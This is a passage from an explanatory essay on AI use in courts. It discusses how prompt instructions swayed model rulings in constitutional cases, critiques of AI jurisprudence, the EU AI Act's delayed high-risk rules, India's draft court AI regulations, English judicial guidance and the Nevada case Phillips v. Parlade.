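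The instructions mattered even more in the abortion and affirmative action cases. Without special instructions, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When Coan and Surden told them to apply originalism, which looks to the Constitution's original meaning, both models overruled those precedents, so whoever wrote the instructions in effect decided the cases.

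Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a judge who asks a model what ordinary people mean by a word still has to decide how to infer that meaning. They also argue that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that judges have no democratic authority to crowdsource the meaning of the law. A survey might show that most people would call a trampoline "landscaping", but somebody must still explain why that should decide an insurance claim.

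These arguments are stronger against the claim that AI makes judging objective than against AI in general, which Coan and Surden recommend using for research and for testing a judge's reasoning. The word "conservation" may mislead, because moving a judgment can change how well people make it. If a court system publishes one instruction for all its judges, people can debate it openly and litigants know it in advance. Judges' rulings would probably also differ less.

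If a court relied on an AI model that follows written instructions, an official could change thousands of rulings by editing one sentence of those instructions. Secure tenure makes it hard for a minister to remove a judge whose decisions he dislikes, but it does not stop him from rewriting the model's instructions. The court would need to protect control over them as carefully as it protects its judges.

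### What the rules say

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. Among other duties, developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace them.

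The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and the Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of them had appeared by October.

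Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Litigants may instead worry about too little protection, since courts can start using a model before the safeguards apply. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on its intended use, so it is less clear how the rules will cover a judge who uses a general chatbot.

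India may go further. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published in June, would limit AI to assisting judges. An official who used AI could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming an opaque system or an invented precedent. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid using AI for judgments, sentencing or assessing witnesses' credibility, and would require audits at least once a year. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* explains that lawyers who used AI to prepare pleadings or evidence would have to tell the court.

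The draft would also prohibit risk scores that estimate whether someone will reoffend or fail to appear, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*. That would rule out tools such as COMPAS and the PSA. Indian judges would still have to estimate those risks when deciding bail, but without a score that anyone could audit.

Two of India's other proposals may be hard to satisfy. The draft bans systems trained on "demonstrably biased" data, but records of past rulings often contain some bias. Read strictly, the ban could exclude most models trained on court decisions. The draft also defines an explainable system as one that can give an understandable account of how it reached its output. If Posner is right, language models can't reliably do this. The draft restricts opaque systems in high-risk uses instead of banning them altogether, and under it courts should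 actively look for ways to improve access to justice with AI.

These rules had not taken effect by late November 2026. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) extended the deadline for public comments to 15 July. In November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft.

Both the EU and India rely on a human to make the final decision, which may protect litigants less than it seems to. Chatziathanasiou cites an experiment in which warnings like those the Wisconsin Supreme Court required for COMPAS did little to stop people from relying too heavily on the machine's advice.

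The judiciary of England and Wales has preferred guidance on AI to detailed regulation. Its first guidance, published in December 2023 and revised in 2025, made judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It accepted AI for summaries and administrative work, but advised judges not to use chatbots for legal analysis or for research they couldn't verify. It also said that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Lord Sumption, by contrast, wants courts to be open about any use of AI.

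A lawsuit in Nevada shows why openness matters. A man sued a state judge, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI to decide his case. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, but he argued that her ruling was not a judicial act because she had given away her official duties. In August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the lawsuit, *Phillips v. Parlade*. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the man had cited no authority showing that the state judge clearly lacked jurisdiction.

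Navarro did not decide whether the judge had used AI, or whether a judge may rely on it entirely. Volokh notes in Reason, an American magazine, that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. But a litigant who doesn't know how the judge used AI will have trouble doing either.
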